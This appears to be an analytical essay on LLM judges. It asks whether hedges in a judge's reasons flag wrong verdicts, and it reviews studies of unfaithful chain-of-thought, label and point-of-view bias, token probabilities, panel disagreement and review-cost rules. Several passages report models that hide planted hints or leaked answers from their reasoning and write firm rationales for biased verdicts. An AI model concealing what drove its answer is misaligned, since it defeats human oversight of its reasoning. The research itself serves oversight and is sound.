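These results show that Gemma could mention the hint, but they don't show that it usually did. If each sample had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 samples mentioned it would be about 0.9. An operator normally sees only one rationale per verdict, and at that rate it would omit the hint 87% of the time.

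They also found, more importantly for judges, that part of the hint's effect on the answer passed through the reasoning even when the reasoning never mentioned the hint. For example, a hint could change which facts a model recalled, and those facts could lead to the hinted answer. Such reasoning did help produce the answer, though it doesn't show why the model recalled those facts. The same defence applies to the reasoning a judge gives before its verdict, but not to a rationale given after the verdict, as in *The Silent Judge*. Still, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning can be faithful even when it follows a fixed conclusion.

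Whether a model mentions a hint also depends on how the hint is presented. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash mathematics and logic problems along with the answer, presented either as a professor's opinion or as restricted data accidentally left in the prompt. On the logic problems, the models acknowledged the professor in 17% to 47% of cases and the leaked data in only 1% to 3%, although the leaks raised accuracy more. On AIME problems, a leaked answer raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 18% to 71%, but the model acknowledged the leak in 3% of cases. For a judge, the equivalent of a leak might be a file name or a stray comment that reveals which system wrote an answer. The operator should remove such details from the prompt rather than rely on the judge to report them.

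### Bias without a planted cue

A judge can also favour one response without any label. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested for this by separately asking opposite questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. They used 4,834 such pairs and asked each question ten times. They flagged a pair when a model's accuracy was at least 50 percentage points lower on one version and its errors matched a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" on that type of question.

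In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no, because India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the researchers reversed the question, it again answered no, arguing that places on different continents can't be south of each other in any meaningful sense. Over 200 attempts at each version, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 to the second. Neither printed argument includes a hedge about its conclusion, so counting hedges would not have caught the wrong one.

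The flagged share ranged from 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini to 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. The reasoning in other pairs may still have been unfaithful, because the criteria catch only large and consistent differences. Arcuschin and colleagues also acknowledge that the two wordings might instead bring different facts to mind, and that those facts lead to different answers. As evidence against this explanation, they found that a model's internal state partly revealed the leaning before the reasoning began.

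The same test works on a judge. The operator asks in one run whether A is better than B, and in another whether B is better than A. A judge that answers yes to both is biased, regardless of the reasons it gives.

### Faithful reasons and useful hedges

Hedges in a judge's reasons may or may not help to find wrong verdicts, whether the reasons are faithful or unfaithful. The table gives a hypothetical judge for each combination.

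| | Hedges help find wrong verdicts | Hedges do not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful reasons** | The judge marks essays by the marking scheme, explains how it did so, and hedges on the rules it most often misapplies. | The judge does the same but writes "it seems" in every rationale. |
| **Unfaithful reasons** | The judge favours answers with the label "new" and writes only about clarity, but hedges when the old answer is clearly better. | The judge does the same but writes just as firmly when the old answer is clearly better. |

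Ahtisham and colleagues allow for the lower left combination when they argue that unfaithful reasons can still be diagnostic. In that combination, the hedges can help a reviewer find the right cases, but the reviewer would then waste time checking clarity, which had nothing to do with the error.

A hedge can also be appropriate and still be a false alarm. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged on 8.2% of their correct answers to complete questions and on 16.4% of their correct answers to questions that left out a key detail. Hedging was appropriate in the second group because the models were guessing and happened to be right. It is also appropriate when a judge hedges on a close call and then decides correctly.

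The cue studies on judges found that the judges' reasons left out a cue that affected their verdicts. The studies didn't count hedges, so they can't show whether the judges wrote more tentatively when the cue led them to the wrong answer.

### Whether hedges miss systematic bias

These studies make it plausible that hedging is a sign of indecision but not of bias. A judge that is undecided between two answers has some reason to hedge. One with a strong preference for new answers would write firmly whether right or wrong, so its errors would read like its correct verdicts. Whether this holds depends on how strong the bias is and on what makes the judge hedge.

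A simple model makes this clearer. Let $m$ be how much better the judge finds the first answer on its content, with a negative value if it prefers the second, and let $b$ be the weight it gives to the label "new". The judge chooses the first answer when

$$m + \ell b > 0$$

where $\ell$ is 1 if the first answer has the label "new" and −1 if the second does. Swapping the labels flips the verdict whenever $|m|$ is smaller than $b$. If the judge has assessed the content correctly, the wrong verdict is the one where the label overrides the content, and the margin behind it is $b - |m|$.

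Suppose one answer is better by 0.8, but the judge is biased toward the other. A weak bias of 1 produces a wrong verdict with a margin of only 0.2, so a judge that hedges on narrow margins would probably hedge. A bias of 5 produces a margin of 4.2, and the wrong verdict looks like an easy case. If hedges depend on this overall margin, they will flag many errors from weak biases and few from strong ones. But if they depend only on how close the answers are in content, the judge would hedge on close pairs however strong the bias, and the hedges would flag many of the pairs where a bias can change the verdict.

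Some evidence suggests that bias suppresses doubt. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared reasoning traces with and without a planted hint and found that "Wait" appeared 30% less often in those with the hint. The paper describes the hint as influencing many small decisions, including whether to backtrack. But the task was question answering, not judging, and "wait" is a sign of rechecking rather than a hedge. A model that already has a suggested answer may also have less to explore.

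Other evidence suggests that bias has most of its effect when the model is undecided, so biased answers would be among the hedged ones. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where the model's initial belief was weak.

The study closest to judging supports both sides. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models assign blame in 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Each model gave a verdict, then explained it in a paragraph. Retelling a story from a different point of view, without changing the events, flipped 24.3% of verdicts. Repeating the original prompt changed about 8%, so most of the flips came from the retelling.

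The explanations also became slightly more assertive after the retelling. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva scored each explanation by subtracting the number of hedges, such as "perhaps", from the number of confident words, such as "clearly", per 100 words. The score rose by 0.048 for first-person versions and 0.082 for third-person ones. The larger rise amounts to one extra confident word, or one fewer hedge, in about 1,200 words, which is too small to notice in a single paragraph. These figures are averages over all the explanations, including those whose verdict stayed the same, so the explanations for flipped verdicts could have become more hedged while the rest became more assertive.

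In their other results, indecision and bias overlap only partly. Stories that got different verdicts from a model on identical runs were more likely to flip when the wording changed. But 37.9% of the stories kept their verdicts through trivial edits and flipped when the point of view changed, so many of the effects of retelling were not just random variation.

They also examined 9,831 reasoning traces from three models for signs of rechecking or reconsideration, this time varying the instructions instead of the story, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict. A model's verdicts agreed across all three sets of instructions in 37.9% of cases when it reconsidered under every set, and in 76.2% when it never reconsidered. Reconsideration in a judge's trace therefore seems to be a sign of an unstable verdict. It probably depends more on the story than on the model, because the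 models tended to reconsider on the same stories. These moral verdicts had no reference labels, so the study can't show whether the unstable ones were wrong more often.

### An experiment that would settle it

Settling the question requires comparing the number of hedges in verdicts that flip when a cue changes with the number in verdicts that don't. The design below uses the labels "new" and "old" as the cue, but any cue known to affect the judge's verdicts would work.

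1. Collect pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, such as code that passes its tests and code that fails them.
2. Run the judge five times with the first answer labelled "new" and the second "old", five times with the labels swapped, and five times with both answers labelled "new".
3. Sort the pairs. A pair is steady if every run gives the same verdict. It is wavering if runs with identical labels disagree. It is swayed if the judge always gives one verdict under one assignment of labels and always gives the other when they swap.
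4. For each group, count how often a hedge applies to the judge's choice between the answers.

The repeated runs are essential because a single flip could come from either bias or inconsistency between runs. The runs with two identical labels measure the effect of having labels at all, which made the results of *Faithful or Fabricated?* hard to interpret. The count should leave out hedges about the label itself, such as "this answer may be outdated", because they are responses to the label, not signs of uncertainty about the verdict.

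If hedges are a sign of indecision but not of bias, wavering pairs will have more hedges than steady ones, but the wrong verdicts in swayed pairs will have no more than the right verdicts in steady pairs. If swayed pairs also have more hedges, the argument fails for that judge and cue. Comparing the two verdicts within a swayed pair tests the model above. If hedging depends on the overall margin, the wrong verdict should have more hedges than the right one, because the label and the content favor opposite verdicts. If hedging depends only on the content, the two should have about the same number.

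The experiment would need only about 200 swayed pairs to distinguish a hedging rate of 25% from one of 11%, roughly the rates that *Wrong with Confidence* found in wrong and right answers. If a judge is as sensitive to the date as GPT-4o was on ELI5, and 30% of pairs are swayed, getting 200 swayed pairs would take about 670 pairs and 10,000 runs. A judge that shifts by only 4 points would need about 5,000 pairs, so it would be better to start with a cue that has a strong effect. The operator should also run the test once with the reasons before the verdict and once with them after, because hedges that form part of the decision may behave differently from hedges in a later justification.

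Van Nuenen and Sachdeva already have a confidence score for each explanation and a record of which verdicts flipped. Comparing the scores of flipped and unflipped verdicts would need no new runs and could give a first indication of whether verdicts with less confident explanations flip more often.

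## Other warning signs and the decision to escalate

An operator can also measure a judge's doubt without reading its prose, by checking the probabilities behind the verdict, running the judge again, swapping the order of the answers, asking other judges, asking the judge for a confidence figure, or letting it decline to decide. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026), a paper on panels of judges, warns that methods based on token probabilities, stated confidence or repeated runs are often biased, unstable, overconfident or expensive. Counting hedges is worthwhile if it catches errors that these methods miss, or catches the same errors for less money.

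### Probabilities of the verdict tokens

Before a model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. For a judge that answers YES or NO, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) looks at the position of the verdict and adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that stand for each answer. If the total is $Y$ for YES and $N$ for NO, then

$$p(\text{YES}) = \frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

Suppose "YES", "Yes" and "yes" have a total probability of 0.56, the forms of "no" have 0.14, and other tokens, such as quotation marks, have the rest. Then $p(\text{YES}) = 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.14) = 0.8$. The written verdict would be the same at 0.51 or 0.99, so $p(\text{YES})$ gives a much finer ranking than the written verdict.

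The operator needs a service that returns these probabilities, and many commercial ones do not. Some return only the 20 most likely tokens, so a verdict outside the list appears to have zero probability. A program that counts "NO" but not "no" will also make the judge seem more certain than it was.

The probabilities can be useless even when they are available. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that they rise above 0.999 when the judge returns its verdict in JSON, a structured format that many programs use. For three Qwen3.5 judges, the probabilities tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones, with AUROCs from 0.32 to 0.49. An operator with labelled verdicts could reverse the signal, which would turn an AUROC of 0.32 into 0.68 but 0.49 into only 0.51, barely better than chance. Without labels, the operator would not know to reverse it and would review the wrong cases.

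### How written reasons narrow the probabilities

Asking a judge for reasons before its verdict can remove most of the information in the verdict token probabilities. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran judges with and without a brief explanation before the verdict. They measured the spread of each judge's probability over the possible verdicts as a standard deviation on a scale from 0 to 1, and averaged the results on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known preferences.

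| Judge | Task | Reasons first | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Scoring one answer | 0.039 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4o | Choosing between two | 0.002 | 0.065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Scoring one answer | 0.060 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Choosing between two | 0.215 | 0.318 |

A model judge that could have given an essay a 6 or a 7 argues for one of those scores before giving its verdict. Once it has argued for a 7, it is unlikely to give a 6, so the probability of the verdict token doesn't reflect the earlier uncertainty about which score to argue for.

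The narrowing often reduced accuracy too. Wang and colleagues found that the probability-weighted average score was more accurate than the single most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. With that average, judges that gave scores did better without reasons in 30 of 40 cases. For example, leaving out reasons raised Llama's accuracy when scoring single answers on RewardBench from 72.7% to 79.3%. When the judges named the better answer instead of giving scores, reasons usually helped, except for GPT-4o on RewardBench. These are older models writing short explanations, so the accuracy figures may not hold for current models.

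*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found the same narrowing when it tested whether judges had nearly chosen the label "conflicting". When the judge had to reply with one letter, the likeliest alternatives to that letter were punctuation and word fragments. The other verdicts had log probabilities between −24 and −30, or less than one chance in 20 billion. In the paper's usual format, the judge gives its reasons before its verdict, and the paper concludes that the verdict token only copies a decision the judge has already made in prose.

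An operator who wants both hedges and informative probabilities therefore has to compromise. Putting the verdict first keeps the probabilities informative, but the hedges then appear in a justification written after the verdict, which can't have influenced it. Running the judge twice, with and without reasons, gives both signals, but from separate judgements that may disagree. Hedges could be most valuable when the reasons come first, because the reasons may express a doubt that the verdict token's probability no longer reflects.

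### Repeated runs and swapped answers

An operator who has only the judge's text can run the same prompt several times and record how often the verdicts agree. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) ran three open models three times each. On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two conversations, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. On SummaC, where the judge decides whether a summary is consistent with its source, a majority vote over the three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than a single run, depending on the model. When a run disagreed with the majority, it must therefore have been wrong more often than the majority was.

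An operator can make a judge repeatable by turning off random token sampling, but this hides the instability without removing it. Haldar and Hockenmaier add that turning sampling off hurts accuracy, but their evidence for this is weak because the drops they measured were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs.

Newer judges are much more likely to give the same verdict when rerun. *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) had six models apply written rules to Korean customer-support dialogues. Chance-corrected agreement between three runs of the same judge ranged from 0.74 for GPT-5.4 nano to 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Agreement between judges from different providers was much lower, at 0.55 with the rules in Korean and 0.71 with them in English. These figures rose to 0.64 and 0.78 when the judges wrote a rationale first. A judge this consistent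 will seldom change a wrong verdict when rerun, so repeated runs are a poor use of money.

Swapping the order of the answers is a better test of a consistent judge, because order should not affect the verdict. If a judge gives Answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.3 when it comes second, Wang and colleagues average the two to get 0.6, a narrow preference that neither run shows alone. The test requires running the judge twice and works only for comparisons. It also misses biases that don't depend on order, such as a preference for longer answers.

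Inconsistent preferences among three or more answers to one question are another warning sign. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. Gupta and Kumar, in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), looked for such cycles in judgements of news summaries. On average, 0.8% to 4.1% of the sets of three summaries they checked formed a cycle, but 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one.

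### Disagreement within a panel

Several different judges can vote on each item. If a share $p$ of them chooses Answer A, the usual measure of their disagreement is the vote entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 0.97 for a vote of three to two, 0.72 for four to one, and 0 for a unanimous vote. Its weakness is that zero. Models with similar training can share a mistake, and then a wrong panel looks as certain as a right one.

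Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tried to find these hidden errors without any labels of right and wrong. Their method, SCUR, starts from the token probability $p_{ijc}$ that judge $j$ gives to Answer A on item $i$ under condition $c$, such as the original answer order or the swapped one. It fits the model

$$\log\frac{p_{ijc}}{1-p_{ijc}} = a_j q_i + b_j + \delta_c + \kappa_{jc} + \epsilon_{ijc}$$

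Here $q_i$ is the panel's shared preference on the item, $a_j$ is how strongly the judge follows it, and $b_j$ is the judge's general leaning towards A. The effect of the condition is $\delta_c$ on the whole panel, plus $\kappa_{jc}$ on that judge alone, and $\epsilon_{ijc}$ is whatever remains. The method then predicts each judge's probability from the other judges' responses and derives three warning signals:

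- **Ambiguity:** the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the panel has no clear favourite.
- **Mismatch:** how far each judge's own probability departs from the prediction, which also rises when the judge itself is unsure.
- **Sensitivity:** how much the probabilities move when the answer order or the marking instructions change.

It converts each signal to a percentile $z$ among other unlabelled items and combines the $K$ signals available:

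$$\text{SCUR} = 1 - \left[\prod_{k}(1 - z_k)\right]^{1/K}$$

On one item where the panel was wrong by three votes to two, the percentiles were 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754, and the score was 0.794. On another item, every judge chose A although people had preferred B. The vote entropy was zero because the judges all agreed, but no other item had a more extreme sensitivity percentile, and the score was 0.967.

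Ba and colleagues compared SCUR with four baselines: vote entropy, the entropy of the panel's average probability, the average of the judges' individual uncertainties, and a method that adjusts the votes for each judge's estimated pattern of mistakes. The entropy of the average probability was the best baseline overall.

| Test set | Items tested | Panel's error rate | AUROC, best baseline overall | AUROC, SCUR |
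|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 3,465 | 34% | 0.674 | 0.696 |
| HaluEval | 4,000 | 19% | 0.728 | 0.732 |
| MMLU | 5,617 | 23% | 0.787 | 0.794 |
| LLMBar | 83 | 37% | 0.623 | 0.654 |
| LLMEval² | 40 | 21% | 0.553 | 0.632 |
| Average | | | 0.673 | 0.702 |

More than half of the average gain comes from LLMEval², which had only 40 test items in each trial. The gain averages about 0.01 on the three large sets. SCUR's result is more convincing on items where exactly the same judges voted the same way. Vote entropy can't separate these items, so its AUROC is 0.5, while SCUR reached 0.693 and the best baseline 0.621. When only the half of the items with the lowest SCUR scores was accepted, 14.7% of verdicts were wrong, compared with 17.4% for the best baseline and about 27% with no selection.

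This requires many judgements. On the two small sets, Ba and colleagues collected 30 per item, from five judges under six conditions. Those judges returned a single letter with no explanation, so the study can't show what hedges would have added. *Wrong with Confidence* reports a lower AUROC of 0.56 for hedges, but that figure comes from question answering, so the two can't be compared fairly.

### Stated confidence and permission to abstain

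The easiest signal to collect is a confidence score that the judge writes beside its verdict, such as "confidence: 90". This requires no special access, but the scores tend to cluster near the top of the scale. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* cites an average of 94%. If nearly every verdict gets 90 or 95, the operator can hardly use the scores to rank them.

Training can spread out the confidence figures a model states. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model on factual questions with a reward of $2c - c^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. If the true chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is $2qc - c^2$, which is largest when $c = q$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. The calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy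 stayed about the same, and the share of errors that the paper classes as strongly overconfident fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. A judge might respond to the same training, but an operator who rents one from a commercial service usually can't change the rewards used to train it.

A judge can also be allowed to answer "inconclusive", which needs no threshold and lets the judge state what is missing. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, gave content-moderation models two such labels, one for insufficient evidence and one for a policy that doesn't cover the case. They propose sending the first kind of case to senior reviewers and using the second to improve the policy. In the bar exam, a judge could use the second label to report that the marking scheme has no rule for a missing citation. The examiners could then settle every essay with that fault by making one decision.

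*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* tested models on 36 cases that stated an exception to a rule only indirectly. The share of verdicts that followed the literal reading ranged from 43% to 92% across models. Some of that disagreement is about what the rule means, and sending each case to a different reviewer could reproduce it.

An "inconclusive" verdict is a good reason to escalate, but judges choose that option so seldom that a definite verdict is very little evidence that the judge is right. *Cherry-pick Override* found that judges chose a definite verdict in cases where their instructions allowed a neutral one, and abstentions made up less than 5% of the data in the moderation study.

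### Prediction sets for scores

When the verdict is a score, an operator may care less about whether it is exactly right than about how far off it could be. Conformal prediction answers this by turning one score into a set of plausible ones. Gupta and Kumar apply it to scores from 1 to 5, using the gap between the judge's score $\hat{y}$ and the human score $y^*$:

$$s_i = |\hat{y}_i - y_i^*|$$

Suppose an operator has 99 essays with expert scores and wants sets of scores that contain the expert's score 90% of the time. The judge matched the expert on 60 essays, missed by one point on 32 and missed by two on 7. With $n$ essays and an allowed failure rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the gap at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$ when the gaps between the judge's and the expert's scores are sorted from smallest to largest. Here the gap at position 90 is 1, so every new set includes the scores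 within one point of the judge's. A score of 4 becomes {3, 4, 5}, and a score of 3 becomes {2, 3, 4}. If the pass mark is 3, the essay scored 3 might really be a fail, because its set includes 2, so it should go to an examiner.

The 90% is an average over new essays like the old ones, so it isn't guaranteed for hard essays or for essays on a new subject. The width of the set can also be misleading. A score of 5 gives {4, 5}, which is narrower than {3, 4, 5} only because the scale ends at 5.

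Gupta and Kumar nevertheless treat width as a sign of how reliable each verdict is. Pooling all judges, they report a correlation of 0.576 between width and the judge's error. Under their formula, the width for one judge and one criterion varies only at the ends of the scale, so much of that correlation may come from differences between judges and criteria. The average widths are more useful. Sets for relevance held about 3 of the 5 possible scores, while sets for fluency and factual consistency held about 4.9, so the judges' scores on those two criteria ruled out almost nothing.

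With enough labelled essays, an operator could make the sets more specific by computing one threshold for hedged scores and another for the rest. If the judge's errors are larger when it hedges, the hedged scores will get wider sets.

### Combining the signals

Each signal misses some errors, so a natural step is to train a small program on several signals together. Bachar and colleagues trained one for moderation models, which decide whether a post or video breaks a rule. Seven of the nine authors work for Zefr, a content moderation company, so the company has an interest in the method's success.

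Their program predicts whether the verdict is right from three groups of features: token probabilities (including the highest probability, the entropy and the gap between the top two options), the model's stated confidence, and whether it answered "inconclusive". It uses ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features while penalising large weights. The penalty helps because many of the features measure nearly the same thing.

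On 1,680 English texts, the program had a higher AUROC than the best single probability measure for all seven models tested. AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.935 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 0.905 to 0.906 for GPT-4o. On 1,500 videos in 12 languages, the program was better for only three of nine models, and it was clearly worse for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.683 compared with 0.752). The video tests contained only 45 wrong verdicts for each model, so small differences there mean little.

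They also built features from the models' written reasoning, such as how predictable its tokens were, but left them out of the results. They write that asking for reasoning inflated the models' confidence and harmed calibration. The main text gives no figures for this claim, but the claim agrees with the narrowing that Wang and colleagues measured. The exclusion is not evidence against hedging as a signal, because the claim concerns probabilities and stated confidence, and the feature list has no count of hedges.

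Qi and colleagues at the recruitment company Indeed come closer to using the text. Their method breaks a judge's reasoning into separate checks and computes three scores: how well the steps agree with the verdict, the margin across individual claims, and how well the reasoning is grounded in evidence. The first score resembles a test for verdict mismatch. A logistic regression on all three reached AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.91 with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, 0.66 to 0.80 with GPT-5.4-mini, and 0.56 to 0.70 with the Qwen3.5 judges. The method needs no extra runs or token probabilities. If these results hold elsewhere, the structure of a judge's reasoning is a considerably better guide to whether its verdict is wrong than its hedges appear to be.

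No published study seems to have measured how much adding a hedging rate to any of these sets of signals improves the prediction of wrong verdicts. An operator who already records token probabilities or panel votes can test this on labelled verdicts by fitting the predictor with and without the hedging rate. There could be no improvement if hedges and probabilities reflect the same doubt.

### When review is worth its cost

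Suppose that review always corrects a wrong verdict and never spoils a right one. Reviewing a verdict costs $c_{\text{rev}}$, and leaving an error in place costs $c_{\text{err}}$. If the chance of error is $P$, accepting the verdict costs $P\,c_{\text{err}}$ on average, so the operator should escalate when

$$P > \frac{c_{\text{rev}}}{c_{\text{err}}}$$

In the earlier example of 1,000 verdicts, 36% of the 138 hedged verdicts were wrong, compared with 17% of the other 862. If a review costs $2 and an error costs $10, the ratio of review cost to error cost is 0.2, and only the hedged group's error rate exceeds it. If a review costs $6.40 instead, the ratio is 0.64, which is higher than both groups' error rates.

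| Policy | Total cost, ratio 0.2 | Total cost, ratio 0.64 |
|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Review hedged verdicts | $1,776 | $2,383 |
| Review everything | $2,000 | $6,400 |

Hedges change the decision only when the ratio is between 0.17 and 0.36. Below that range the operator should review every verdict, and above it the operator should review none, whether or not the judge hedged. A stronger signal widens the range because it sorts the verdicts into groups with more extreme error rates.

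The error rates are estimates, so a ratio close to one of them leaves the choice open. With these counts, the 95% interval is about 28% to 44% for the hedged group and 15% to 20% for the rest. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they correct a share $r$ of wrong verdicts and spoil a share $s$ of right ones, the rule becomes

$$P\,r - (1-P)\,s > \frac{c_{\text{rev}}}{c_{\text{err}}}$$

If reviewers correct 60% of wrong verdicts and overturn 5% of right ones, the left side is about 0.18 for the hedged group, so review is no longer worthwhile at a ratio of 0.2.

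The ratio of 0.64 comes from Bachar and colleagues, who based it on reviewers' pay and the estimated loss from customers who leave after an error. They report that their program cut the cost of moderating the text set with GPT-4o-mini from $132, under the best single measure, to $38. Accepting every verdict would have cost $127. But their formula for total cost is

$$C = c_{\text{err}}\,M + (c_{\text{rev}} - c_{\text{err}})\,T + c_{\text{rev}}\,F$$

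where $M$ is the number of missed errors, $T$ the errors that reviewers caught and $F$ the right verdicts they reviewed needlessly. A caught error already saves money by not counting in $M$, and the formula then subtracts its cost a second time.

The sum can be redone from the published scores, which imply that the program escalated 148 of 900 verdicts, including 105 of the 150 errors. Counting each error as 1 and each review as 0.64, the 45 missed errors and 148 reviews add up to about 140, only 7% less than the 150 for accepting every verdict. The program still does better than the single measures, which escalated more than twice as many verdicts. The double counting also halves the break-even point to 0.32, which is low enough that the hedged group in the example would go to review even though this would raise the total.

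Some operators can't quantify the harm from a wrong verdict and would rather limit how many they accept. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) sets a threshold on the entropy of the verdict tokens to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. It compares that limit with a cautious upper estimate of the error rate instead of the observed rate. If 10 of 100 accepted verdicts in the labelled sample are wrong, the estimate at 95% confidence is about 16%, which satisfies a limit of 20% but not one of 15%. A limit of 5% requires at least 59 accepted verdicts in the sample, even if none of them are wrong.

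The study's judges checked factual answers and searched the web when unsure. With a 20% limit on errors, Qwen3-8B judging another copy of itself could accept 7% of its verdicts on one question set without searching and 82% with it. With a 5% limit, no judge could accept more than 21% on any set. People would review the remaining verdicts, although the study did not include that step. The formal guarantee covers thresholds fixed in advance. Trying many pairs of thresholds to find the best one weakens it, so the paper also offers a stricter version. In the main results, another model decided which verdicts were wrong, so the reliability of the limit depends on how accurate those labels are.

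Whichever rule an operator adopts, reviewers should spend some of their time checking a random sample of accepted verdicts. Otherwise, they will miss errors caused by biases that don't show in the judge's reasoning.

### Changes to the judge

A threshold applies only to one judge, one prompt and one kind of work. When the error rate in the earlier example fell to 4%, only about 9% of the hedged verdicts were wrong, so reviewing them at a ratio of 0.2 would lose money. After any change of model or prompt, the operator should run the new judge on a fixed set of labelled items and re-estimate each group's error rate. The random sample can reveal slower changes, including any that a provider makes without notice.

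Some changes do little harm. When Badshah and colleagues repeated their searches about three months later, fewer than half of the top results were the same, but the old thresholds still kept error rates within the limits. They used the same judge both times, so their result doesn't justify skipping the test when the judge changes.

Training can make a model's uncertainty easier to see in its text or remove the signs of it. In a second experiment on factual questions, Guo and colleagues taught a model to write a marker when it was unsure. Without the marker, a right answer scored 5 points and a wrong answer lost 2. With it, a right answer scored 3.5 and a wrong answer scored 0. Under this scoring, using the marker gives a higher expected score when the chance of error is above 43%. The share of wrong answers with the marker rose from 38% to 59%.

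Suppose a developer trains a judge with an extra point for sounding sure, whether or not the verdict is right, because readers prefer firm explanations. Firm wording then scores higher however uncertain the verdict is, so training pushes the judge to stop hedging. In the example, the 50 hedged errors would be worded as confidently as the other 150, and the operator would have 1,000 confident verdicts, 200 of them wrong. Choosing prompts or judges by how decisive their reasons sound can have the same effect without any training.
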